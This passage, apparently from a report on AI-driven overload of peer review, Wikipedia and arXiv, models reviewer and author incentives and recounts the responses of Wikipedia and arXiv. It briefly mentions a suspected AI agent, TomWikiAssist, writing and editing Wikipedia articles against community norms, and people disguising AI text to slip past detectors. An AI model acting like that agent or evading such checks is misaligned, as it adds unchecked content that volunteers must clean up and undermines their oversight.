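The values in the table meet these conditions. Authors prefer acceptance-oriented research once more than a third of reviews rely on proxies (y = −α/β), and reviewers prefer proxies once more than 40% of authors do such research (x = −γ/κ). The point x = 0.4, y = 1/3 is a saddle point, where neither authors nor reviewers have a reason to change, but almost any disturbance grows. The system then moves toward either the good outcome, in which all research is exploratory and all review is careful, or the bad outcome, in which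 no research is exploratory and no review is careful.

The line dividing the starting points that lead to each outcome, called the basin boundary, runs through the saddle. Liu and colleagues find it exactly, using two functions:

F(x) = γ ln x − (γ + κ) ln(1 − x)

G(y) = α ln y − (α + β) ln(1 − y)

If x\* and y\* are the coordinates of the saddle, the boundary is the downward-sloping curve on which G(y) − G(y\*) = m[F(x) − F(x\*)]. With m = 1, the illustration gives these points:

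| Share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research | Share of proxy reviews above which the bad outcome follows |
|---|---|
| 20% | 54% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 80% | 7% |

Suppose half the authors in each of two communities do acceptance-oriented research, and 20% of reviews rely on proxies in the first community and 30% in the second. In both, authors at first return to exploration while reviewers turn to proxies. In the first community, enough authors return in time, and proxy reviews peak at about 22% before dying out. In the second, the share of acceptance-oriented authors dips only to 49% before proxy reviews pass one third, and then both shares climb towards 100%.

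The outcome also depends on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. If reviewers in the illustration adapted four times as fast, the boundary for a community with half its authors doing acceptance-oriented research would drop from 25% to 18%, and the first community would end badly too. But when fewer than 40% of authors do acceptance-oriented research, faster reviewers speed up the return to careful review. Liu and colleagues tried 1,681 starting points with their own inputs. Of these, 462 led to the good outcome when reviewers adapted slowly, and 642 did when reviewers adapted sixteen times faster.

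A heavier load raises γ, because reviewers save more time by not checking. If γ reaches 0, the good outcome stops being stable and the community moves to the bad one. Lowering γ to −0.2 doesn't reverse this, because the bad outcome remains stable until γ falls below −0.5. This is a tipping threshold with hysteresis. The same happens with α, which rises when acceptance-oriented research takes less effort. The community tips to the bad outcome when α reaches 0 and recovers only if α falls below −0.6.

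### Temporary support and lasting recovery

In the bad state, an author who returns to exploratory research gets little credit from reviewers who don't check, and a careful reviewer does more work for little benefit. Neither side gains by changing unless the other changes first. An outside institution can change this by paying reviewers for careful work or by having some submissions checked carefully at its own expense.

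Support works from any mixed starting point if it is strong enough and permanent. In the illustration, that requires a reward for careful review above 0.3, or careful audits of more than two thirds of submissions. With Liu and colleagues' inputs, the thresholds are 0.2 and three quarters. Auditing three quarters of submissions with outside staff would come close to replacing the review system, and Liu and colleagues don't subtract the cost of those audits from the benefits they report.

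Temporary support can be enough because it only has to move the community across the basin boundary, after which ordinary incentives continue the recovery. Liu and colleagues start a simulation with 80% of authors and 80% of reviewers in the bad habits and give careful reviewers a reward of 0.3. If the reward stops after 42 units of model time, the community slides back, but after 43 it recovers fully. These units don't correspond to months or years, so the result can't be used to estimate how long a real programme should last.

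It does suggest that a programme shouldn't stop as soon as reviewing improves. In the illustration, if 80% of authors still do acceptance-oriented research when the money runs out, the recovery lasts only if proxy reviews have fallen below 7%. If only 20% of authors do, the recovery lasts even with proxy reviews at up to 54%. In the model by You and colleagues, by contrast, extra checking capacity helps only while it lasts.

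Several changes remove the bistability altogether:

- **Weaker feedback on reviewers.** If κ in the illustration falls below 0.2, careful review always pays, and authors follow. Recruiting reviewers in step with submissions could do this, as could making claims easier to check.
- **Weaker feedback on authors.** If β falls below 0.2, exploratory research pays even when every reviewer uses proxies, so the good outcome is again the only stable one.
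- **Higher output.** When Liu and colleagues let acceptance-oriented authors submit twice as many papers, with the cost per paper unchanged, such research paid however careful the reviewers were. Only the bad outcome was left.
- **A greater reward for catching errors.** If careful review becomes more worthwhile as acceptance-oriented papers spread, the two groups can chase each other in endless cycles. This seems quite plausible, since a careful reviewer has more to catch when more papers are weak.

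Limiting the number of accepted papers leaves both outcomes possible but makes the good one worse. In the simulation, a quarter of authors then continue with acceptance-oriented research, even though nearly all review is careful. Both outcomes also remain possible if a few people switch strategies at random.

The proxy state is not necessarily worse for science. With Liu and colleagues' inputs, reviewers accept 65% of submissions in either state. If an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one, the accepted work is worth 40% less in the proxy state. If it is worth 1.2 times as much, the accepted work is worth 20% more. Authors and reviewers behave the same way whichever relative value is correct, so we can't tell from publication counts which one is.

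All these inputs are illustrative. Liu and colleagues say they don't know where any real conference lies on their map, and nobody has measured the four payoffs. Disagreement between reviewers is a poor guide to how much checking they do, because reviewers who are all impressed by the same polish will agree with each other. The ICLR scores in the previous section, where disagreement rose only slowly as submissions grew, are therefore weak evidence that κ is small.

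The payoffs may also shift after a reform. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a synthesis of 230 publications and institutional records, describes how safeguards against manipulation can lead people to find ways around them. The game doesn't model this response. Soon after a community crosses the boundary, authors could learn to please the new reviewers as well.

### When editors can't tell who is good

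Achim's model has a fixed number of researchers, so the problem in it doesn't come from a growing number of papers. Each researcher knows how promising their project is. The editor sees only the submission's scope, or how broad and ambitious it is, and decides how thoroughly reviewers will examine it. Researchers want thorough review because it establishes the value of their work. Strong researchers are more willing to take on a broad project to get that review, so scope helps the editor tell them from weak ones, as long as broad work takes a lot of effort to produce.

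Suppose getting the treatment meant for strong work is worth six weeks of effort to a weak researcher, and each additional experiment takes two weeks. The editor can keep weak researchers out by expecting three additional experiments. If AI tools cut the time per experiment to one week, the editor has to expect six, and if they cut it to half a day, sixty. Reviewers have to check all of them. Achim proves more generally that as production takes less effort, preserving any fixed difference in treatment eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

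The editor therefore has to treat strong and weak work more alike. Even before the distinction disappears, the editor misallocates reviewers' time. Strong work gets less scrutiny than it deserves, because giving it more would make it more tempting to imitate. Weak work gets more than it deserves, so that weak researchers accept the treatment meant for them.

Cheaper production also makes more research worth doing. Achim's technological threshold is the level of technology past which this benefit has run out and only the damage to sorting remains. Past it, making production even cheaper never increases the verified knowledge that a given amount of reviewer time yields, and often reduces it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Achim proves that this threshold exists but doesn't show where it is. Crossing it needn't cause any sudden change.

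Reviewers volunteer more time when they expect each hour to establish more knowledge, so they add to the loss by giving less time when their work becomes less productive. Suppose that 10% more reviewer time yields about 5% more verified knowledge, and that the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the time given. Under Achim's formula, the feedback then dies out after turning a 3% loss at fixed reviewer time into a loss of about 4%, with reviewers giving about 2% less time.

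It could be stronger in principle. Achim notes that the model can have several equilibria, but he compares only those with the most reviewer time, so his theorems neither establish tipping nor rule it out. Under his stability condition, tipping would require 10% more reviewer time to yield more than 20% more verified knowledge over some range, with the same reviewing costs. That might happen if a little review is nearly useless and a little more is decisive, but diminishing returns seem more likely.

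How far verified knowledge declines depends on the kind of checking. In Achim's computed example, a reviewer can stop as soon as decisive evidence turns up. The editor ends up treating strong and weak researchers the same, after which further cost cuts change nothing and verified knowledge levels off. If much of the remaining checking must still be done after decisive evidence turns up, giving strong researchers broader projects and lighter review can remain efficient. In that case, the editor keeps making sacrifices to prevent imitation, and verified knowledge keeps declining. It approaches a level above zero, because treating everyone alike always yields some verified knowledge.

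The result reverses if the editor can observe quality directly. Weak researchers then gain nothing by imitating strong ones, so the editor doesn't need to demand extra scope. When research takes less effort to produce, more projects become worthwhile, and both verified knowledge and reviewer time rise or stay the same. Reviewing takes the same effort and uses the same checking tools in both versions, so private information accounts for the whole difference.

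Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues as evidence that editors are losing useful signals. Among manuscripts written with the help of language models, those with more sophisticated writing were less likely to be published, the opposite of the pattern in other manuscripts. This finding is about writing style rather than scope, however, and a thorough set of experiments may remain hard to fake for longer than good prose.

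One remedy is to replace the lost deterrent with a fee. In Achim's example with two types of researcher, a fee that rises with scope can restore the result the editor would get by observing quality. A flat fee can't, because it costs the same whichever treatment a researcher aims for. Journals that charge a fee typically charge a flat one. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found fees at 113 of 500 economics journals, including 68% of the top 50 and 2% of the bottom 50. He also points out that rejected papers go to lower-ranked journals, so a fee reduces total demand for referees only if authors give up, try fewer journals or choose ones that ask for fewer reports.

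Another option is to limit how many papers each author can submit. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, argues that a quota makes authors reveal which of their manuscripts they think are best. Unlike a demand for more scope, a quota keeps working when manuscripts become easy to produce. Its weakness is that an author with an unusually large number of good papers can't submit them all.

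### What would have to be measured

The model by You and colleagues requires measuring the share of claims that reviewers actually check and the accuracy of the resulting scores, which venues don't normally do. The number of reviews isn't a substitute for the share of claims checked. To measure accuracy, You and colleagues suggest rerunning a sample of published experiments. The spread of the rerun results would estimate how much papers really differ, and the gaps between reported and rerun results would estimate the proxy errors. They say their theory would be wrong or incomplete if scores stayed accurate for long in a field with high pressure and noisy proxies.

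The important quantities in the game are the two feedbacks, β and κ. To estimate β, a venue could send the same set of exploratory and acceptance-oriented papers to careful reviewers and to reviewers using proxies, and compare the acceptance rates. Rewriting one paper in several styles would show only that reviewers respond to style. To estimate κ, the venue could randomly assign reviewers different loads and record what they check. It would also need to know whether acceptance-oriented authors add to the load. Positive values of β and κ wouldn't be enough to establish bistability. Researchers would still have to show that authors' and reviewers' preferences reverse at the extremes, which is harder because few venues are near those extremes.

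Achim's model depends on how well editors can predict quality from what they see. Audits could test whether broader papers are still better, and whether that link weakens fastest in fields where the work needed to produce a paper has fallen most. Fields where editors have an independent way to judge quality should suffer less. Computer-checked proofs offer a partial test, since they show that a result is correct but not that it matters. It would also help to know how much verified knowledge an extra hour of review produces, and whether reviewers volunteer more when they expect to see better papers.

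A trial of temporary support could distinguish between the models more directly than any of these estimates. A funder could pay for careful review at several similar venues, for randomly chosen lengths of time, and keep measuring the results after the money stopped. If the model by You and colleagues is right, the improvement should fade everywhere once capacity returns to its old level. The game predicts that it will fade where support was short and last where support was long enough for authors to change as well. In Achim's model, at least when there is only one equilibrium, extra reviewer time should bring no lasting gain unless editors also find a better way to recognise good work.

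## Wikipedia, its bots and AI-written articles

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and changes usually appear immediately, with volunteers checking them afterwards. If the volunteers are overloaded, readers see the errors, whereas an overloaded journal makes authors wait because it checks work before publishing it. Wikipedia also keeps a public record of nearly every edit, so researchers can study what happened when its checking capacity suddenly dropped.

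### Who checks an edit

The fastest checks are automatic. ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers have run on English Wikipedia since 2010, uses machine learning to spot vandalism and undo it. It is set to be cautious, and according to its user page, it catches about 40% of vandalism and wrongly flags about 0.1% of good edits.

People deal with most of the rest. Some patrol the feed of recent changes, often with software that flags suspicious edits and lets them undo an edit with one click. Others check new articles. According to Wikipedia's new pages patrol page, patrollers see every new article unless its author has earned an exemption, and they look first for serious problems such as personal attacks and copyright violations. An article can pass with many smaller faults.

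Newer editors usually have to submit a draft to a process called Articles for Creation, which works much like a journal, with a queue and resubmissions. An experienced editor accepts the draft, declines it with a chance to try again, or rejects it permanently.

Finally, any reader who notices a mistake can fix it, and for an obscure subject that may be the only real check. Henner (2026), who once chaired the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reports that page views have fallen 9% since 2016 while the internet grew by 83%. Wikipedia probably has somewhat fewer readers to catch mistakes, though a 9% fall over a decade is modest.

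### What happened when ClueBot NG went down

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG failed four times, each time for a few days to a few weeks. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these failures as natural experiments. Vandals presumably didn't know or care that the bot was down, so the amount of vandalism stayed roughly the same while the capacity to deal with it fell.

The time to revert a damaging edit almost doubled. Volunteers reverted a significantly smaller share of edits at first, but eventually got to the rest. Geiger concludes that people took over the bot's work but did it far more slowly.

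A rough calculation suggests that the volunteers weren't overwhelmed. If the bot undoes 40% of vandalism almost instantly and people take an average time T to deal with the other 60%, the overall average is 0.6T. If the bot fails and people handle everything at their usual speed, the average rises to T, 1.67 times as long. That accounts for most of the near-doubling, so the extra work may have slowed each volunteer only a little. The 40% figure may not apply to 2011, and other bots were still running, but the result is consistent with volunteers having plenty of spare capacity.

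This is the best evidence that a large wiki can lose an important part of its defences and recover, but it has limits as a guide to synthetic content. None of the failures lasted long enough to wear people out. Vandalism is also easier to deal with: a patroller can recognise an insult in a biography without looking up a source, and people are unlikely to copy it into another article.

### Early growth and the loss of newcomers

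Vandalism was a bigger problem for Wikipedia before anti-vandalism bots became widespread. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky and colleagues (2007) estimated that during this earlier period, from 2003 to 2006, a reader's chance of opening a damaged page was small but rose exponentially. A self-reinforcing process could explain that curve, but so could Wikipedia's very fast growth in those years, if vandals multiplied faster than the volunteers who cleaned up after them.

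Bots and stricter rules helped control the damage, but they may also have driven away some of Wikipedia's future editors. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, investigated why the number of active editors on the English edition had been falling since 2007. They found that newcomers had become much less likely to stay, and identified strict quality control and automated rejection tools as key causes. Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker (2014), in *Accept, decline, postpone*, concluded that reviewing drafts before publication made newcomers less productive.

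If they are right, this is the closest that English Wikipedia has come to hysteresis. A surge in load led to tougher defences, which drove away people who might have become patrollers, and those people did not come back when growth slowed. Having fewer patrollers would make automation more necessary. But nobody has shown that each round of this loop was strong enough to cause another of the same size. Newcomers may also have left for other reasons, such as the easy articles having already been written. The damage was mainly to Wikipedia's openness, since bots made up for much of the lost labour.

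*LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* (Bayer and Bri, 2026) summarises a study by Ryan McGrady of more than 20 million entries in Wikipedia's log of blocked users from 2004 to 2024. Most of the recent entries are automated blocks of open proxies, servers that hide where an edit comes from. Excluding these, McGrady found that blocks had become longer and the stated reasons vaguer. He thinks volunteers have coped with more work partly by automating it and partly by becoming less tolerant.

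### How much of Wikipedia is AI-written?

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two AI detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag at most 1% of articles written before March 2022, when few people used language models. At that setting, the detectors flagged up to 5.36% of the new articles. Subtracting the false alarms leaves about 4.4%, which they treat as a lower bound because detectors miss some AI text.

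The flagged articles had about two-thirds as many footnotes per sentence as new articles in general, and about a fifth as many links to other pages for their length. Brooks and colleagues examined the 45 articles that both detectors flagged. Eight promoted a business or something similar, and eight pushed a view on a political subject. Others were well-structured articles on snakes or fungi by people who seemed to know the subject. Most of the 45 already carried a warning from a moderator or a bot, which suggests existing checks were catching at least the more obvious cases.

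*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates a different quantity, the influence of language models, at about 1% in certain categories of article. Even a small share of Wikipedia's text can mean a lot of work if each article takes hours to check.

### Real sources that don't support the text

The most careful look at that work comes from Wiki Education, a charity that trains students and others to edit Wikipedia. It brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes how the charity ran all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before ChatGPT's release. About half of the charity's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand.

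They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. In more than two-thirds, a plausible sentence cited a real and relevant source that didn't contain the information, which is harder to spot. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Such a claim may still be correct, but the reader can't tell from the source.

The clean-up probably took far more time than the editors had spent creating the articles. The staff moved some articles back to private drafts, cut others down to a few sentences and proposed the worst for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors then objected to several of the deletions, so removing even text that a checker had found worthless took more work.

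This sample isn't typical of Wikipedia because it consists of articles by beginners. Human editors also misread sources, and the audit didn't report how many articles without an AI flag would have failed the same test. Still, the audit shows that we can learn little about AI text from the 2011 outages, because patrollers found the vandalism when it looked wrong, whereas most of the edits that Wiki Education reversed looked acceptable at first.

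In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education also found a little evidence of copying, the process that causes tipping in the error-stock model from the first section. In a handful of cases, Pangram flagged a student's draft because the student had copied an AI-written passage from an existing article as a starting point. Brooks and colleagues note that copying can also happen when someone translates an AI-written article for another language edition. Nobody has measured how often either happens. In the model, copying made a large difference when each uncorrected error produced one copy every twenty days, which seems very high for an encyclopedia.

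From autumn 2025, Wiki Education checked its participants' edits in near real time. It automatically emailed people whose text Pangram flagged and removed such text from live articles. Based on the earlier trend, staff had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to articles that term, but only 5% did. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a mid-year update, reports that the flagged share of students' content peaked in spring 2025 and has since dropped to just above 10%. Most of the flagged text is in drafts and exercises.

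Participants who want their text restored must quote the passage in the source that supports each claim. This moves much of the checking to the person who added the text. It probably also deters people from pasting in text they haven't read, much as self-screening deters authors from submitting weak papers to a journal.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because there was no comparison group and Wiki Education says it can't measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Some participants may have learned to disguise their AI text. Wiki Education also has paid staff and knows who its students are, whereas ordinary patrollers are volunteers who often know nothing about the person behind an account.

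### Making AI text quicker to remove

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion. That pace is reasonable when an article takes days to write, but someone with a chatbot can produce dozens in an afternoon. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* (2025) reports the editors' reasoning that if people can generate bogus articles quickly, editors need to be able to delete them just as quickly.

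In August 2025, English Wikipedia therefore let administrators delete some AI-written articles without a discussion. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* (2025) describes two grounds for doing so:

- **Leftover chatbot phrases.** The article contains wording meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your article about…", which suggests that the person who posted it never read it.
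- **Obviously false sources.** The article cites books or studies that don't exist, or sources on an unrelated subject, such as a paper about a beetle in an article on computer science.

An administrator can check for either in minutes, which makes the rule practical but also limits what it can catch. Most of the articles flagged by Wiki Education cited real, relevant sources, so the second test would have missed them. Ilyas Lebleu, a founder of a volunteer group that cleans up AI text, called the rule a "band-aid".

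The community went further in November 2025 with a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). It didn't cover additions to existing articles. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a ban on using these models to generate or rewrite any article content. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models still allows editors to use suggestions for improving their own prose, provided they review them and the model adds no content of its own. Editors may also still use AI to help with translation.

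More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and most supported the change (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Earlier that month, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than even a person using a language model could. Administrators were also receiving more and more complaints about AI text, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes a description of editors as "being overwhelmed".

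A ban doesn't by itself reduce the work of finding AI text, but Wikipedia's rules on presumptive removal of AI-generated content help more. Once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, they may undo that person's edits without reviewing each one. Anyone may restore an edit, but must first check the content and its sources. Checking a dubious paragraph could take an hour in the library, and that work now falls to whoever wants to keep the paragraph instead of whoever wants to remove it.

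This doesn't increase capacity as defined here, because editors are removing text without checking it to the usual standard. They will delete some accurate paragraphs along with the bad ones. But it does stop unchecked text from staying up just because nobody has time to examine it. For an encyclopedia, losing a few good paragraphs may well do less harm than leaving that text up.

Software also does part of this work. One filter has checked new edits for possible AI-written text since December 2025, and another has checked for citations that may come from a chatbot since September 2026. Later that month, the English edition began to warn people who paste in text with hidden traces of a chatbot. The warning appears before the edit is saved, so it can reduce the number of edits patrollers need to check as well as help them find those edits.

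AI systems might also take over some of the checking. Wiki Education is looking for a tool that compares each claim with its source, which would address the main fault its audit found. Bayer and Bri describe a study in which language models identified biased edits with only 64% accuracy, when guessing would have given 50%. But the study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a model from Mistral, all now old, so it is a poor guide to what current models could do.

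### The queue of drafts

Articles for Creation offers the best figures on whether reviewers are keeping up. Samwalton9-WMF (2025), a Wikimedia Foundation employee who analysed the reviewers' workload, counted the drafts that editors accepted and deleted each year:

| Year | Drafts accepted | Drafts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13,088 | 106,242 |
| 2021 | 12,752 | 131,854 |
| 2022 | 10,408 | 119,702 |
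| 2023 | 12,377 | 113,947 |
| 2024 | 12,209 | 104,986 |

ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, but draft deletions kept falling for the next two years. Most deletions come at least six months after a draft's last edit, so these totals lag behind submissions. Even so, a surge of worthless drafts in 2023 should have raised deletions by the end of 2024.

In 2025, monthly submissions were about 23% above their earlier average, and reviewers completed about 25% more reviews. Samwalton9-WMF had expected the additional submissions to be worse than usual, but acceptances and refusals grew by about the same proportion, so the share of drafts accepted hardly changed. The count leaves out drafts that administrators deleted without a formal review, which often happens to blatant AI text.

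The number of different drafts grew by only about 13%, so each draft was submitted about 9% more often on average than before. This is a mild version of the recycling that adds to reviewers' work at journals. Chatbots could plausibly be contributing, since they make it easy to revise a draft within minutes of a refusal, but the data don't identify the cause.

Volunteers periodically hold drives to clear the queue. After one drive, the backlog fell below 500 in early June 2025, then began to grow again, as it had after earlier drives. A queue behaves this way when reviewers normally handle slightly fewer drafts than arrive and occasional drives make up the difference. The backlog returns because new drafts keep arriving, and there is no sign that a long queue itself leads to more drafts.

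When reviewers are busy, some of the best drafts may wait the longest. During a drive in November 2023, the acceptance rate rose from about 16% to 31%. Reviewers said they were more willing during drives to take on long or complex drafts, including good ones that had been waiting for some time.

On this evidence, English Wikipedia has responded to overload by slowing down when its bot failed and by changing its rules three times in under a year to deal with AI text. The available figures show no sign of tipping, but they end in October 2025, before the spread of AI agents that worried Lebleu. By that October, The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, was reporting a rise in blocks for misuse of language models.

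The bigger gap in the evidence concerns errors that never enter a queue. Nobody had noticed most of the problems in Wiki Education's articles until its staff went looking. Large wikis already had many such errors. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung*, a German newspaper, examined 1,000 random articles in the German edition and found problems in more than a third, according to heise online. About 20% contained outdated information, and nearly as many contained false information. If AI text is slowly adding to these errors, the backlog of drafts could stay short, but a yearly audit of randomly chosen articles would reveal the increase.

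### Greenlandic and other small editions

Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, and some have only one or two people to check everything. The Greenlandic edition looks like the clearest case of collapse. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over managing it around 2021, people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written virtually every article, and he began by deleting almost everything.

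In 2025, the committee responsible for Wikipedia's language editions decided to close the Greenlandic edition and move its remaining content to the Incubator, a site for trial editions. The reasons given were that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, the edition had barely grown in five years, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translators had often produced nonsense, which the one active administrator had to find and delete. The closure was also meant to protect the language, since learners and software might treat the nonsense as real Greenlandic.

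Machine-translated text filled much of the edition, but it probably didn't cause the collapse. Wehr's purge came before ChatGPT. Only about 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, and hardly any of them contributed to the edition. With one competent checker, even a few bad articles a week could use up the edition's capacity to check them.

The purge resembles a test for tipping. After it removed nearly all the bad articles, the edition stayed small and weak because almost no Greenlandic speakers came to write for it. If the large stock of bad articles had been holding the edition back, deleting them should have given it a chance to recover. The edition may have been stuck in another way, since an edition with few good articles attracts few readers, and so few new editors. To test that, researchers would need to compare it with editions that did find a group of regular editors, in languages with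 a similar number of speakers.

The "doom spiral" in the title of MIT Technology Review's article is a stronger candidate for tipping. AI translators learn from text on the web, and Wikipedia may supply much of that text in a language with little else online. Bad articles could then make translators worse, and people using those translators would add more bad articles. This feedback should matter far more in Greenlandic than in English, where any one article is a tiny part of the training data. It is unknown whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, and developers could break it by leaving unreliable Wikipedia editions out of their training data.

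A small edition can also go badly wrong without AI. In 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia in something closer to misspelled English. The mistakes had gone uncorrected for years because, as with the Greenlandic edition, so few speakers were checking. But the Scots edition had more people who could help. The publicity brought in volunteers to help clean up, and the edition was still open in November 2026, with about 34,000 articles and three administrators.

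A high share of automated content does not lead to closure either. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, notes that programs generated more than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. A single user generated over a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic edition. Many older bots filled in a template from a database. In 2002, for example, a bot used census data to make short articles about American towns. If the data are sound, such articles contain few claims that need separate checking, and a programmer can correct a mistake in thousands of them at once. A chatbot's errors differ from one article to the next, so someone has to find each one.

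Small editions can use some safeguards from large ones. The warning about text pasted from chatbots became standard in every other language in October 2026, two weeks after its introduction on English Wikipedia. It should save some lone administrators a little work. But it relies on traces that chatbots leave in copied text, so it is unlikely to stop someone from pasting in a page of bad Greenlandic from an ordinary translation program.

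## arXiv's doubled submissions and its limits on authors

arXiv's checks fall somewhere between Wikipedia's and a journal's. A volunteer glances at each paper before it goes online, and the rest of the scientific community can argue about it afterwards. In October 2026, after submissions had doubled in two years, arXiv limited everyone to two new papers a month.

### A minute per paper

arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators* describes the work as quick screening by subject experts. They check that a paper is in the right subject area and that professional researchers are likely to find it interesting. They don't referee it or send the authors comments. A typical day might involve ten papers and take about ten minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it.

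Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, told Singh (2025) that moderators relied on "the one look approximation to peer review". An experienced moderator knew the field and could usually tell when an author didn't. Moderators had always judged papers partly by how they looked, which worked well while a convincing paper took effort to write. With chatbots, the abstract and any single paragraph can look reasonable, and the missing steps only become obvious when somebody tries to follow the argument.

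Screening all of September 2026's papers at a minute each would take about 670 hours, which is not much when split among a few hundred people. Papers that need a proper read take much longer.

Posting by default also hides part of any overload from arXiv's staff. They can count the suspicious papers waiting in a queue, but if a tired moderator misses a bad paper, it goes online and nobody may notice.

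### How fast the load grew

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives arXiv's submissions for three Septembers. Singh's article supplies the approximate figure for 2025.

| September | Submissions | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2025 | about 26,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 55% |

The last figure may exaggerate the trend. The count by Nee and colleagues in the first section averages about 28,800 submissions a month from January to August 2026, and September was 40% above that. In 2025, September was only about 15% above the January to August average. Either submissions jumped suddenly in September 2026 or the two counts cover slightly different things.

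Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

Moderators' work probably grew faster than submissions did. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers held for a closer look had risen even faster. September's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, put much of the blame on "a relatively small proportion of authors" who submit many low-quality papers and take a disproportionate share of moderators' time. He added that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

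arXiv says only that it has hundreds of volunteer moderators, so this rough estimate assumes there are 240 and that a fifth of papers need a closer look. If both numbers had stayed fixed, each moderator's share of flagged papers would have risen from about 17 in September 2024 to 34 in September 2026. At an assumed half hour per paper, 34 papers would take 17 hours, while a glance at every paper in the moderator's share would take less than three. The true increase was probably larger because the share of papers held back has been rising, unless arXiv recruited many more moderators.

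### Four rules in a year

arXiv already had ways to slow down unusually prolific authors. Moderators could limit them case by case, and since 2024 nobody could have more than three papers in process at once. From October 2025 it added four broader rules, most of which move work away from the moderators.

The October 2025 rule covered surveys and position papers in computer science, which 404 Media reported were arriving by the hundreds each month. Authors now had to show that a journal or conference had already accepted the paper after peer review. The Decoder notes that arXiv had never officially accepted either kind of paper and that moderators had let them in at their own discretion. Moderators can check proof of acceptance in a minute, while judging a long survey might take an afternoon. But journals and conferences, which have overload problems of their own, still have to judge the papers,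 so the total amount of checking falls only if some authors give up.

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an email address from a university or similar institution had been enough to start submitting. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to a rise in fraudulent submissions. Ginsparg had told Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters. He had watched a chatbot produce a professional-looking paper with no technical content in under five minutes. The chatbot also advised registering with an institutional email address to get the paper onto arXiv.

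The third rule, in May 2026, was a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to Dietterich's announcement, quoted by 404 Media, a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references that don't exist or a chatbot's remarks to its user. arXiv holds all the co-authors responsible, though for a collaboration of thousands it would ask the group to identify and discipline whoever posted the paper. When a ban ends, arXiv may still require an author's papers to have passed peer review, a condition Sigurðsson says it typically drops after three papers.

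These tests, like Wikipedia's grounds for speedy deletion, are quick to apply but miss poor work that has been cleaned up. An author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks that the references exist can still submit a paper with no substance.

Submissions kept growing despite the three rules. They might have grown even faster without the rules, and the bans were aimed more at bad papers than at volume. By October 2026, Dietterich was complaining about people who submit a lot, whereas a year earlier Ginsparg had worried about newcomers. Endorsement does little to limit someone who already has an account and can now write a paper every few days.

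The October 2026 limit deals with those people directly. It applies in every field, and rejected papers count towards the limit of two. Boboris explains that moderators used to step in when someone submitted far more papers than a person could plausibly write, but that AI has made it unclear how many that is. She calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what good practice should now be.

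### What a quota makes authors do

Lawford's argument, mentioned earlier, is that a quota uses knowledge that only authors have. Lawford supposes that an author has M manuscripts and may submit K of them. As long as each submission has some chance of doing the author good, the author will use all K slots, and will use them on the K best manuscripts. If the manuscripts' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of the submitted ones is

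1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1))

With two slots, the average is about 0.63 for an author with three manuscripts, 0.86 for one with ten and 0.93 for one with twenty. Without a quota, the author would submit everything, and the average would be 0.5. Extra manuscripts therefore can't make the submitted ones worse, even if most of the extras are rubbish. An AI tool that helps someone write twenty papers instead of ten doesn't add to the load, because the author still submits two.

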